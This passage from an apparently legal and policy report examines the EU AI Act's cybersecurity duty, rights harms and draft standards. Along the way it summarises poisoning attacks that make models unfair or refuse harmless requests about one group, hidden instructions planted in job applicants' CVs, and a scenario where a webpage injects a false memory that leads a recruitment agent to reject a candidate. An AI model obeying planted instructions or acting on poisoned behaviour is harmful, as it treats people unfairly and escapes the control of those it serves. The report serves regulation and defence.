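The second check should therefore fail for different reasons from the first. Alber and colleagues screened their models' answers against a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. Poisoning the language model does not alter that database, although an attacker could look for false claims it does not cover. In the hospital, the limit on waiting time and an examination of the patient likewise do not depend on the image's pixels. A provider that relies on two checks should test them with attacks designed to defeat both, and use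 the results in its risk assessment.

### Security in product-safety rules

EU product law treated security as a condition of safety before the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to include information security in their software's risk management and to specify protection against unauthorised access. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazardous situation.

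The turning point for cars came in 2015, when two researchers showed they could take control of a Jeep over the internet and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. UN Regulation No. 155 now requires carmakers to run a certified system for managing cyber risks and to assess each vehicle type. It has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

The medical and machinery rules are broad enough to cover an altered X-ray or a robot given deceptive inputs, but they do not list attacks such as data poisoning or adversarial examples. The AI Act was meant to fill these gaps. Its July 2026 amendment treated the three sectors differently.

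Medical devices remain under both laws, so the hospital's ranking system will have to meet Article 15 as well as the device rules from 2 August 2028. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, complained in *AI omnibus* (2026) that manufacturers still face overlapping obligations. Under the amendment, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where device rules and similar laws already give equivalent protection. It may then limit the corresponding duties in the AI Act, including those in Article 15, provided it does not lower the overall level of protection. A general duty to keep intruders out does not seem enough to replace measures against poisoning.

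Machinery now belongs to the group of products whose detailed requirements come from sector law. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, published by EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the Act's. Until then, the regulation's general clause on malicious attempts also has to cover AI-specific attacks.

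Cars were already in that group. When the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The amendment also lets member states allow tests of these systems in real traffic, under an agreed plan.

### The shortage of documented injuries

None of the experiments described here injured anyone, and none of the incidents involving deployed systems included an injury caused by an attack on a model's learned behaviour. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insider who slips 250 poisoned images into a radiology dataset, and estimates that such an attack could go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months or longer. The paper presents its scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. The attack on Synnovis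 also supports the sceptics, because criminals disrupted patient care without needing to fool a model.

The absence of reports would be more reassuring if hospitals could easily tell injuries from AI-specific attacks apart from the results of ordinary errors, but few would compare a stored X-ray with the scanner's original. If investigators recognise a share d of such injuries, and have recognised none, then a standard statistical bound (at 95% confidence) puts the true number at no more than about

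3 / d

There have been at most about six injuries if half of them would be recognised, and at most about 300 if only one in 100 would be. Nobody knows the actual share, and these upper limits are not evidence that even one injury has occurred.

The objection is a good reason to distrust any confident figure for injuries from AI-specific attacks, but a much weaker reason to ignore such attacks, especially where a machine acts on an output at once or a patient follows advice without seeing a doctor. The hospital's cheapest precautions are a limit on waiting time and a practised routine for sorting X-rays by hand. They are useful whether or not the objection is right, because they also protect patients when the ranking system misses a collapsed lung without being attacked, which can happen in 18% of cases.

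## How does an attack lead to a breach of fundamental rights?

A fundamental right can be breached without anyone being injured. A hospital employee who reads a colleague's medical file out of curiosity immediately intrudes on the colleague's private life, even if the file is unchanged and nobody mentions it. There are therefore often fewer steps between attack and harm than there were for the patient with a collapsed lung.

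The EU's Charter binds the EU's institutions and, when they apply EU law, its member states, but not criminals. A criminal's attack can still lead to a breach of the Charter because public authorities have to protect people's rights as well as respect them. Laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) pass much of that duty on to the hospitals, employers and companies that run the systems. After an attack, the legal question is usually whether these organisations did enough to prevent it.

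### Which right depends on which security property

| What the attack damages | Example | Main Charter rights at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A model or an archive leaks a patient's diagnosis | Private life (Article 7), protection of personal data (Article 8) |
| Integrity of outputs | A poisoned screening tool rejects more women | Non-discrimination (Article 21) |
| Availability | A benefits office cannot process claims | Social security and assistance (Article 34), health care (Article 35) |
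| Integrity of logs | Nobody can reconstruct why a bank refused a loan | Effective remedy and fair trial (Article 47) |

Attacks on confidentiality lead most directly to a breach of a fundamental right, because the disclosure itself violates the right and cannot be undone. A successful membership inference attack may be enough if a person's presence in the training data suggests a diagnosis.

An altered output breaches Article 21 only if it disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, or puts a group that shares such a characteristic at a greater disadvantage without a good reason. An attacker who delays every X-ray by the same amount endangers patients' health but does not discriminate between them.

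An outage affects rights by disrupting the services that depend on the system. A family without savings may be unable to pay the rent if a benefits office stops processing claims for three weeks. Articles 34 and 35 largely leave the details to national law, so a short delay will rarely breach them. The emergency arrangements can also breach rights, for instance if the office accepts claims only by telephone and so excludes deaf people.

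A person who challenges a decision needs evidence of how it was made, and logs can provide it. In EU discrimination cases, once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. An attacker who deletes the logged scores can leave the claimant without those facts. The JRC suggests that standards could require a minimum set of log entries, including times, software versions and users' actions and decisions.

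A provider can make tampering visible by storing a checksum with each entry, calculated from the entry and the previous checksum:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Changing one old entry changes every later checksum. An intruder could recalculate them all, so someone outside the system should keep a copy of the latest checksum. Checksums cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start.

### What courts expect of whoever holds the data

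In *I v Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV was a patient at the hospital where she worked, and began to suspect that her colleagues had read her file. Staff had free access to the patient register at the time. The system showed only the five most recent times a file had been opened, named the department but not the person, and deleted this information once the file went back to the archive. The Finnish courts rejected her claim because she could not prove that anyone had read the file unlawfully.

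The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to private life. It held that Finland could not place the burden of proof on the applicant when the hospital's poor records had made proof impossible. It also held that a chance to claim compensation afterwards was not enough, and called for "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access". The court is not an EU body, but the right to private life in the EU Charter has the same meaning as the right the court applied, so the case also matters in EU law.

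No computer system can literally meet that phrase. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk to people's rights and freedoms, taking into account the state of the art and cost. It mentions encryption, ongoing confidentiality, integrity and availability, the ability to restore access to data after an incident, and regular testing.

The EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply this in case C-340/21, decided in December 2023. Hackers had stolen data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, and that national courts must assess whether the measures actually taken were appropriate to the risks. But the organisation holding the data has to prove that they were, which largely solves the problem the nurse faced. An organisation also can't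 escape liability merely because a criminal caused the damage, and a person's fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage.

Later judgments have refined this last point. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (January 2024), shop staff gave a customer's documents to the wrong person and got them back within half an hour. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage. In *Quirin Privatbank* (September 2025), a bank sent an outsider a message about a job applicant's salary. The court held that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the person proves both the feeling and its connection to the breach.

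These judgments concern ordinary systems, but their reasoning should also apply to AI. A hospital hit by a completely new attack on its model would not automatically be liable. A hospital that had never tested its model for leaks would struggle to show that its measures were appropriate, since such tests are now well known.

### When the weights themselves are personal data

Article 32 applies only to personal data, so it matters whether a trained model contains any. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone using all means reasonably likely to be used could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through queries. Authorities should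 decide case by case, and may consider how well the model resists attacks such as membership inference and model inversion.

The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average is not enough. This test is hard for medical models to meet, because Knolle and colleagues found attacks that performed close to guessing on average but were highly successful against a few patients.

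If the X-ray model fails the test, the vendor has to protect its weights as it would protect a patient file. If a thief copies them, the vendor must normally report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of learning about it. Every hospital that installs the model may also be storing data about patients it has never treated.

In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that data stripped of names may be personal for one recipient but not another, depending on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. By the same logic, weights could be personal data for the vendor, which has the original images, but not for a hospital that has no means of linking them to anyone. The case was not about AI models, so it is uncertain whether this reasoning extends to them.

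### Poisoning a model against one group

An attacker can shift a screening tool's errors from one group to another without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose a tool assesses 800 men and 200 women who have applied for jobs, and judges 900 of them correctly. If it is wrong about 80 men and 20 women, the error rate is 10% in both groups. If an attacker changes the tool so that it is wrong about 40 men and 60 women, the error rate becomes 5% for men and 30% for women, but the overall accuracy is still 90%.

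Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed an early attack of this kind. They measured unfairness by a ratio:

D = P(favourable decision | disadvantaged group) / P(favourable decision | advantaged group)

A value of 1 means that both groups receive favourable decisions equally often. Under a US employment guideline, values below 0.8 are a warning sign, but EU law sets no fixed threshold.

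The attacker starts with a training record, gives it a false label, and adjusts its other details step by step, each time increasing the unfairness of a model trained on the altered data. Solans and his co-authors tested the attack on records of 6,167 offenders in Florida, a common dataset for studying predictions of reoffending. Unfairness rose, and accuracy changed less. An attacker who had neither the model nor its training data could prepare the attack on a substitute, but this version became erratic once the poison exceeded about 20%, and sometimes reduced accuracy enough to attract attention. The attack also had less effect on decision trees than on models similar to the substitute.

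Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, added a simpler method that needs no gradients. The attacker picks a real record, such as a woman with good credit, and adds false records of women with nearly identical details and bad credit. A second method lets the attacker choose what to damage by maximising

error + λ · unfairness

where a larger λ puts more weight on unfairness. The study also tried an existing attack designed only to reduce accuracy, which worked well for that purpose but did little to fairness. A provider that checks its defences only against accuracy attacks could therefore miss an attack on fairness. As for motives, Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that someone might want to profit from biased loan decisions, or to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair.

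Newer attacks are stronger but not always harder to detect. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) define a maximally unfair model as one that decides purely by group, favouring everyone in one group and nobody in the other. They prove that an attacker who can add unlimited poisoned records can make a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model, behave this way. They also attacked four kinds of model on three datasets, using gender to define the groups. When they added as many poisoned records as there were clean ones, their measure of unfairness reached its maximum in four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

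Accuracy fell by 4 to 42 percentage points in these tests. The combination that lost only 4 points also showed the smallest rise in unfairness, and all the others lost at least 18. A vendor that checked only accuracy would notice losses this large, although Chan and Tong describe the attack as stealthy if nobody monitors fairness. Backdoors may be harder to spot. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes one called Un-Fair Trojan, which increased unfairness between groups without reducing overall accuracy.

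Attackers can also exploit the way developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) taught models to refuse harmless requests about a chosen group. In one test, a model summarised CVs and then judged the candidates. With 1% of the training data poisoned, it rejected 27% of suitable candidates from Stanford University, but only 2% when the same CVs named another university. The poisoned model tended to refuse to summarise the Stanford CVs, so it judged those candidates without seeing their qualifications.

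In another test, a medical chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, but very few of the same questions from others. The effect of the poisoning persisted after further training on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. Article 21 clearly prohibits refusing patients a service because of their ethnic origin. Discrimination based on university is less clearly covered, because university is not a protected characteristic, though it may be linked to social origin. The models tested were older versions of Llama, and other models may behave differently.

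A paired test, which changes only the group named in a CV, can expose this attack cheaply. If the tool wrongly rejects 27% of one group, the chance that 20 suitable CVs all pass is

0.73²⁰ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

But the tester has to guess which group the attacker chose. A vendor that tests for sex and ethnicity would probably not think to test for graduates of one university.

An attacker can also exploit bias that a model already has. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) turned an image filter that companies use to detect sexual content into a tool for sorting faces by demographic group, without changing its training or weights. Their software searched for changes to the faces that made the filter's scores differ between groups, then used the score to infer each face's group. The filter's users are not harmed, but an attacker may infer the ethnic origin of the people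 in the photographs without their consent or the system owner's knowledge. Article 15(5) covers attempts to alter a system's use as well as its outputs, which fits this attack well.

### Hidden text in job applications

Attacks on recruitment software by job applicants are already common in practice. Applicants hide text in their CVs, for instance in white letters on a white background, so that the software reads text that a recruiter does not see.

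ManpowerGroup, the largest US staffing company, finds hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). One CV contained an instruction to always rank a candidate called Adrian first. Another had over 120 lines of code hidden in the file data of a portrait photo. The Independent reports that the 10% figure comes from the company's new AI system and that the overall share is probably in single digits. The hiring platform Greenhouse estimates the share at 1%. A study of about 200,000 real CVs, cited in *ResumeShield* (2026), also found that about 1% contained hidden text and that the share was rising.

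By contrast, a Greenhouse report covered by Fortune (2025) found that 41% of US job seekers admitted to using such tricks. The figures measure different things, since someone who used a trick in only one of 50 applications is included in the 41% but adds only one CV to a count of documents.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that over 90% of the hidden text consisted only of data, such as lists of skills or invented experience, rather than instructions. Such data would also work against an older program that counts keywords, so under the replacement test it does not exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, whereas hidden instructions do. If about 1% of CVs contain hidden text and fewer than a tenth of those contain instructions, then fewer than one CV in 1,000 contains hidden instructions.

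*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) classifies these instructions as an attack on the integrity of the evaluation. The victim is another applicant, who loses a place on the shortlist and will probably never find out. This is unfair, but it becomes discrimination only if it systematically disadvantages a protected group. That is conceivable, because the 2026 measurement study found that applicants' use of hidden text varies with their demographics, industry and type of job.

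Nobody has shown how often hidden instructions in CVs change the outcome in real hiring. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* says its researchers chose not to test this, and that some applicants may have used a template without knowing what it contained. The Star quotes job seekers who believe the instructions helped them, while recruiters told Built In that the instructions do not influence their software. *ResumeShield* uses a better measure, counting an attack as successful only if the screening result changes, but its CVs are all synthetic. The evidence therefore supports the claim that attempts are frequent, but does not establish how many applicants have lost a job as a result.

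### Does cybersecurity law protect rights?

When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for most connected products and software, it claimed that the law would also strengthen fundamental rights "to a certain extent". The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People's rights depend on digital products, such as a camera in their home.
2. An attacker who exploits a weakness in such a product can infringe those rights.
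3. The law makes manufacturers reduce such weaknesses.
4. The law therefore protects fundamental rights.

The cases on leaked records show that the first two premises are sound. The third depends on whether manufacturers comply and whether authorities check. Even if all three hold, they support only a weak form of the conclusion, that the law removes some of the causes of infringement.

An AI system can be biased even if nobody has attacked it. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. Even perfect security would not have removed this bias, because protecting a model's integrity means preventing unauthorised changes to it, whether or not the model is fair.

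Security is still needed because nobody can rely on an unprotected system to keep respecting everyone's rights, even if it does so now. A vendor may prove in March that its tool treats men and women alike, but the proof may no longer hold in April if an intruder can replace the model's weights.

Chiara (2025) similarly argues in *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* that the law's own security requirements contain no mechanism to ensure that products respect rights, and that a product that meets all of them can still endanger rights. For example, security software that searches a company's network for intruders may process large amounts of personal data.

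Chiara finds more protection in the rules on enforcement. Under Article 57 of the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities can act against a product that complies with the Act but still poses a significant cybersecurity risk and certain other risks, such as breaching an EU or national law that protects fundamental rights. The authority checks the product against a specific law, such as the GDPR, and can order its withdrawal from the market. Data protection authorities do not have that power, so Chiara concludes that the Act does add protection.

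Article 82 of the AI Act goes further because it directly covers risks to fundamental rights. An authority could use it against a screening tool that unfairly excludes people without identifying a specific obligation that the tool had broken. But that requires a judgement about rights, and Chiara doubts that product safety authorities have the staff or experience to make it. Article 85 of the AI Act also gives affected people an individual right to complain to these authorities, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not.

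### Whose risk counts

A risk assessment can consider every attack and still leave out people's rights. The draft cybersecurity standard has a note about harm to an organisation, which comes from the general information security vocabulary, ISO/IEC 27000. The JRC wants risk assessment and mitigation plans to cover fundamental rights as well.

The choice can reverse the order of priorities. For a recruitment company, the expected loss from an attack is roughly

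p · d · c

where p is the chance of the attack, d the chance that someone discovers it, and c the cost to the company if they do. For applicants, the expected number of people harmed is p · n, where n is the number wrongly rejected. Discovery does not come into it.

Suppose a poisoning attack has a 5% chance of happening and would make a company's hiring system wrongly reject 200 women. If the attack would have a 2% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the company €500,000, the company's expected loss is €500. An outage with a 10% chance of happening and a cost of €50,000, which everyone would notice, has an expected loss of €5,000. The company would deal with the outage first, although the poisoning would on average deny ten women a fair chance at a job. A better-hidden attack appears less important to the company because it is less likely to be discovered and so has a smaller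 expected loss.

The draft does refer to rights elsewhere. Its introduction acknowledges that attacks on AI systems can harm safety, health or fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC define fundamental rights by reference to the Charter and adopt the AI Act's definition of risk, which is about harm in general. One of the draft's principles is that the draft does not replace requirements on data governance, human oversight or the protection of fundamental rights. Its results are meant to feed into the provider's overall risk management, where harm to people could still be counted. But an attack that the security team had already dismissed because it would cost the company little might never reach that stage. A provider can avoid this by using the Act's definition of risk from the start, and the standards bodies could help by deleting the note or adding harm to people to it.

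Recital 77 of the AI Act addresses the same gap for high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act and can use that Act as a route to compliance. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77* page, the cybersecurity risk assessment should cover attempts to alter a system's use, behaviour or performance, including through data poisoning, and, "as relevant", risks to fundamental rights. The recital does not cover the hospital's ranking system, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. It can cover a recruitment tool, whose provider could hardly argue that rights are irrelevant, since the risk to applicants' rights is a main reason the AI Act lists such tools as high-risk.

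## What does the law require of a provider, and by which routes can it comply?

The first sentence of Article 15(5) requires a high-risk system to be "resilient" against "unauthorised third parties". The second requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the third lists the attacks that those solutions must address "where appropriate".

A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). Several of these phrases are open to dispute, and the standard that should make them concrete is still a draft.

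### Is a paying customer a third party?

An intruder who breaks into the hospital's image archive is clearly an unauthorised third party, but it is less clear whether a user with a valid account can be one. For example, a recruiter who pays for a screening tool might find a prompt that makes it sort candidates by ethnic origin, even though the provider trained it to refuse. Because the recruiter has a contract and permission to use the tool, the provider could argue that Article 15(5) does not apply.

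It makes more sense to ask what the recruiter had permission to do. The contract allows the recruiter to use the tool but not to override its limits. The draft standard from CEN and CENELEC supports this reading, since it includes unauthorised use of an asset under "attack". It also treats direct prompt injection as an attack, and its definition does not require the attacker to be an outsider. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, which implies that a user can be an attacker, but they do not discuss who counts as a third party.

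Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. This would apply to the recruitment company if it rebuilt the tool itself.

An employee of the X-ray vendor who slips false grades into the training data is not a third party in the ordinary sense either. But the last sentence of Article 15(5) covers attacks on training data without specifying who carries them out. Article 9 also requires providers to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse as part of their risk management system. A provider would therefore gain little by arguing that the attacker was a customer or an employee.

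### "Resilient" and "appropriate"

Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, whereas Article 15(5) requires them only to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues therefore think the Act is slightly stricter about accidents. The difference is probably small in practice, because Article 9 allows some residual risk from both accidents and attacks, and Article 15(5) adds duties that Article 15(4) lacks, such as detecting an attack and repairing the damage.

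Under Article 8, what is appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Adversarial training against many-step attacks probably meets that standard because researchers have used it for years, whereas a defence that appeared in one paper last month would hardly do so. Neither Article 8 nor Article 15 mentions cost, unlike the GDPR's rule on security. A provider that leaves out a well-known defence because it is expensive therefore has a weaker excuse under the AI Act than under the GDPR, although the word "appropriate" leaves some room to argue that cost matters.

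The required level of protection can also rise after the sale. Article 15(1) requires systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle", so protection that was adequate in 2028 may not be enough in 2031. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act does not define "lifecycle" and elsewhere uses "lifetime", which might mean only the years in operation. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on sale. That should not help a provider whose data was poisoned during development, because the finished product still has to meet Article 15.

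The Act also does not define "relevant circumstances". Nolte and colleagues take the phrase to mean any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC define circumstances more narrowly, as "situational, short-term" conditions, and use "environment" for long-term factors. An old hospital network shared by dozens of devices would be part of the environment, but a vendor should still consider it because it affects how easily someone could alter an X-ray on its way to the model.

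### What the list leaves out

"Model flaws" does not fit well in a list of attacks, because a flaw is something an attacker exploits. Nolte and colleagues suggested reading the term as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. The draft standard seems to fit this reading, since its contents list includes "model or algorithm exploitation testing" and gives model flaws their own set of measures.

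Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, and its omission of organisational measures could matter more. Such measures could include a rule that two people must approve every change to the training data, or a plan for who does what after an attack. Article 15(4) mentions them for robustness, and the GDPR and the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of important services, require them for security. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures, but note that Article 26 requires deployers to do so.

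The deployer's duty applies to the hospital and does not affect how the vendor handles its training data. Article 17 fills more of the gap, because it requires providers to have a quality management system with written procedures, including for data management. The CEN and CENELEC draft includes organisational solutions in its scope, but lists the recommended organisational controls in an "informative" annex, which providers do not have to follow.

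A provider also depends on its suppliers. The hospital's vendor cannot investigate a possible backdoor in the original image model if the company that trained it refuses to answer questions. Article 25(4), as revised in July 2026, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. This duty does not apply to a supplier that makes a component publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the vendor used a free and open-source model that only classifies images, it would have to find its own evidence that the model is sound.

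### A list that fits agents badly

The Commission's 2021 proposal listed data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and the legislators later added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks. These categories suit a model that receives an input and returns an answer better than they suit an AI agent.

Suppose an AI recruitment agent reads CVs, looks candidates up online, sends out invitations and keeps notes for later use. An applicant puts an instruction on a personal website that makes the agent save a false note that a rival has withdrawn. A week later, the agent acts on the note and rejects the rival. The applicant has not altered the training data or the pre-trained model. The website is arguably an input designed to make the model err, but the damage also depends on the agent's memory and its power to reject people without human approval, neither of which the list mentions.

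The list of attacks in Article 15(5) sets a minimum. Under the paragraph's third sentence, solutions "shall include" measures against these attacks, and the first sentence covers any attempt to exploit the system's vulnerabilities. Article 9 also requires the provider to identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. A provider that knows its agent reads strangers' websites would struggle to argue that an attack through those websites was unforeseeable.

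The reply is convincing as law, but it gives an engineer little guidance. The draft standard has a clause on threats to generative AI, including language models, but according to its contents list the clause takes up about a page. The clause also lacks the separate headings for preventing, detecting and repairing that each attack on the Act's list receives. The amendment's new list of technologies for assessment bodies includes "Agentic AI", so the legislators did have agents in mind in 2026. An assessor may therefore be authorised to examine agents even though the standard has little specific advice on them.

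### When the model cannot be fixed

In 2023, the Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* set out four principles for applying the cybersecurity requirement. They were based on the Commission's proposal for the Act, but the reasoning still fits the final text.

Under the first principle, the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its components. The ranking model does not have to withstand every altered X-ray if the rest of the system catches the alteration or limits its effect. This principle is compatible with the component-by-component assessment that Nolte and colleagues recommend.

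Secondly, compliance requires a security risk assessment based on the system's design. The vendor has to work out which attacks could reach its product and what they would do to patients, and then choose the defences. Copying a general list of defences would not be enough.

The third principle calls for a continuous approach that combines proven cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI. The vendor's plan should therefore cover access rights and software updates as well as tests for poisoning, and the vendor should keep following it after the sale.

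The fourth principle concerns the limits of current methods for securing models. The Joint Research Centre concluded that a system with an imperfectly protected model can still comply if other measures reduce the risk enough. But some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies may not be able to comply unless their designers add new controls of proven effectiveness.

The Act does not exempt types of system that are hard to secure, which implies that some products should not go on sale. The hospital can comply by confining its language model to a fixed list of findings, even if nobody ever prevents prompt injection completely. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can change patients' prescriptions may be unable to comply, because the restrictions that would make it safe would also defeat its purpose.

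### Twenty-five headings for five attacks

The draft standard, prEN 18282, is meant to turn all this into practical instructions. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells it for €149.80 or more. The free sample contains only the contents list, introduction, scope and some definitions, so it shows how CEN and CENELEC have organised the requirements but not how strict they are.

A provider first describes the system's circumstances and assets. It then identifies the AI-specific vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them and the resulting risks. Next, it turns to measures, which the draft organises under five headings (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control) for each item in the Act's list: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. CEN and CENELEC define a control as a measure that limits, contains or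 manages the consequences of an attack over time.

For the hospital's vendor, the measures against two of the attacks might look like this.

| Heading | False urgency grades in the training data | Attempts to find out whose X-rays are in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept data only from known hospitals, and record who graded each image | Train with differential privacy |
| Detect | Have a second doctor regrade a random sample | Flag accounts that submit X-rays of people the hospital is not treating |
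| Respond | Stop training and isolate the suspect images | Suspend the account |
| Resolve | Delete the false grades, retrain and test again | Retrain with stronger protection, and replace the old model |
| Control | Limit waiting times, so that a wrong score can delay a patient only so long | Limit queries, so that one account can learn about few patients |

Most research on these attacks is about the first two rows. The others matter because prevention will sometimes fail, and a vendor with no plan for retraining might leave a poisoned model in use for months. The "Resolve" row also shows why a confidentiality attack is harder to repair. A vendor can replace a model that gives urgent X-rays the wrong score, but an attacker who has learned a patient's diagnosis will still know it.

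The next step is testing, for which the draft has separate clauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and "composite" tests that combine attacks. Another clause covers the events in a system's life that trigger new tests. Finally, the provider documents each step, from the circumstances to the test results, and includes what deployers need to know in the instructions for use.

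CEN and CENELEC state four principles for interpreting the draft:

- It applies to high-risk systems, but providers of other systems can use it too.
- It covers AI-specific risks and complements other requirements, including conventional cybersecurity, without replacing them.
- Techniques are still developing. If one is "not reasonably attainable", a provider can use another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation.
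- Nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, so the measures aim at appropriate resilience and do not guarantee protection against every attack.

The third principle will probably cause the most argument. It is sensible, because a small vendor cannot train 100 large language models to certify a majority vote. But it also lets a provider replace a difficult measure with an easier one, and the public may never see the justification because technical documentation is normally confidential. How well the principle works will depend on whether assessors and authorities reject weak justifications.

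### From draft to presumption

The Commission originally wanted the AI Act's standards by April 2025. When they were late, CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure through an "exceptional package of measures" from October 2025 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). According to the law firm CMS, the package keeps the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, as the final step. Some members of the technical committee warned that the changes could undermine consensus, while supporters said they balanced urgency with transparency.

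The enquiry on the draft cybersecurity standard opened on 7 May 2026. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) lists a 12-week ballot in *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), which would have ended on 30 July. Germany took public comments until 15 July. The public records do not show the result of the vote. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists the draft as under development, although it already lists another AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, as published. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, but that catalogue entry dates from the start of the enquiry.

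Publication alone has no legal effect under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, and cites it in the Official Journal only if it does. For EN 18286, the process took about three months. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

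At that pace, a cybersecurity standard published in January would create a presumption from about mid-April 2027. It could easily take longer, because the bodies may have to revise the draft after the enquiry, and a security standard may be harder to review than one on management procedures.

On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). This matters to patients and job applicants because a committee is in effect deciding how much protection against attacks they can expect, and they would have to buy its draft to find out.

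### Choosing a route

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. The Act also offers two ways to benefit from work done under cybersecurity law, and a provider that uses none of these three routes can prove compliance with its own evidence.

| Route | Who can use it | Effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | Any provider of a high-risk system | Presumption of compliance for whatever the standard covers | Draft only |
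| Cyber Resilience Act (its Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems that both laws cover | The system counts as compliant if it meets three conditions | The law applies in full from 11 December 2027 |
| Cybersecurity certificate (Article 42(2)) | Providers with a certificate or statement of conformity from a recognised EU scheme | Presumption for whatever the certificate covers | Little use yet against AI-specific attacks |
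| The provider's own evidence | Any provider of a high-risk system | No presumption | Available |

Most providers will probably use the harmonised standard, but the resulting presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. A provider would therefore have to prove conventional security separately. An authority can also challenge the presumption with evidence that a system is insecure.

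The Cyber Resilience Act route still leaves the provider with much of the work, because it has three conditions. First, the product must meet that law's essential security requirements, such as having no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. Second, the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must meet the law's requirements. Third, the product's EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

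The third condition prevents a provider from relying on ordinary security alone. The general requirements do not name data poisoning or adversarial examples, so a manufacturer could secure its update process perfectly without testing its model. Its declaration would then contain nothing to demonstrate that the product meets Article 15. The route therefore mainly spares a provider from running two separate procedures, and does less to reduce its work on the model.

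In July 2026, the legislators copied this rule into Article 42(3) of the AI Act. They explained in the amending regulation that they wanted to make the link between the two laws more visible, not to change it. The new paragraph refers to the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions, so providers must still meet all three. Accuracy and robustness remain separate duties.

Many providers cannot use this route, including the hospital's vendor, whose product is a medical device. The Cyber Resilience Act covers recruitment software that a company installs on its own computers, but generally not a service that customers use only through a website. The supporting standards are also new. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first to 18 November 2026.

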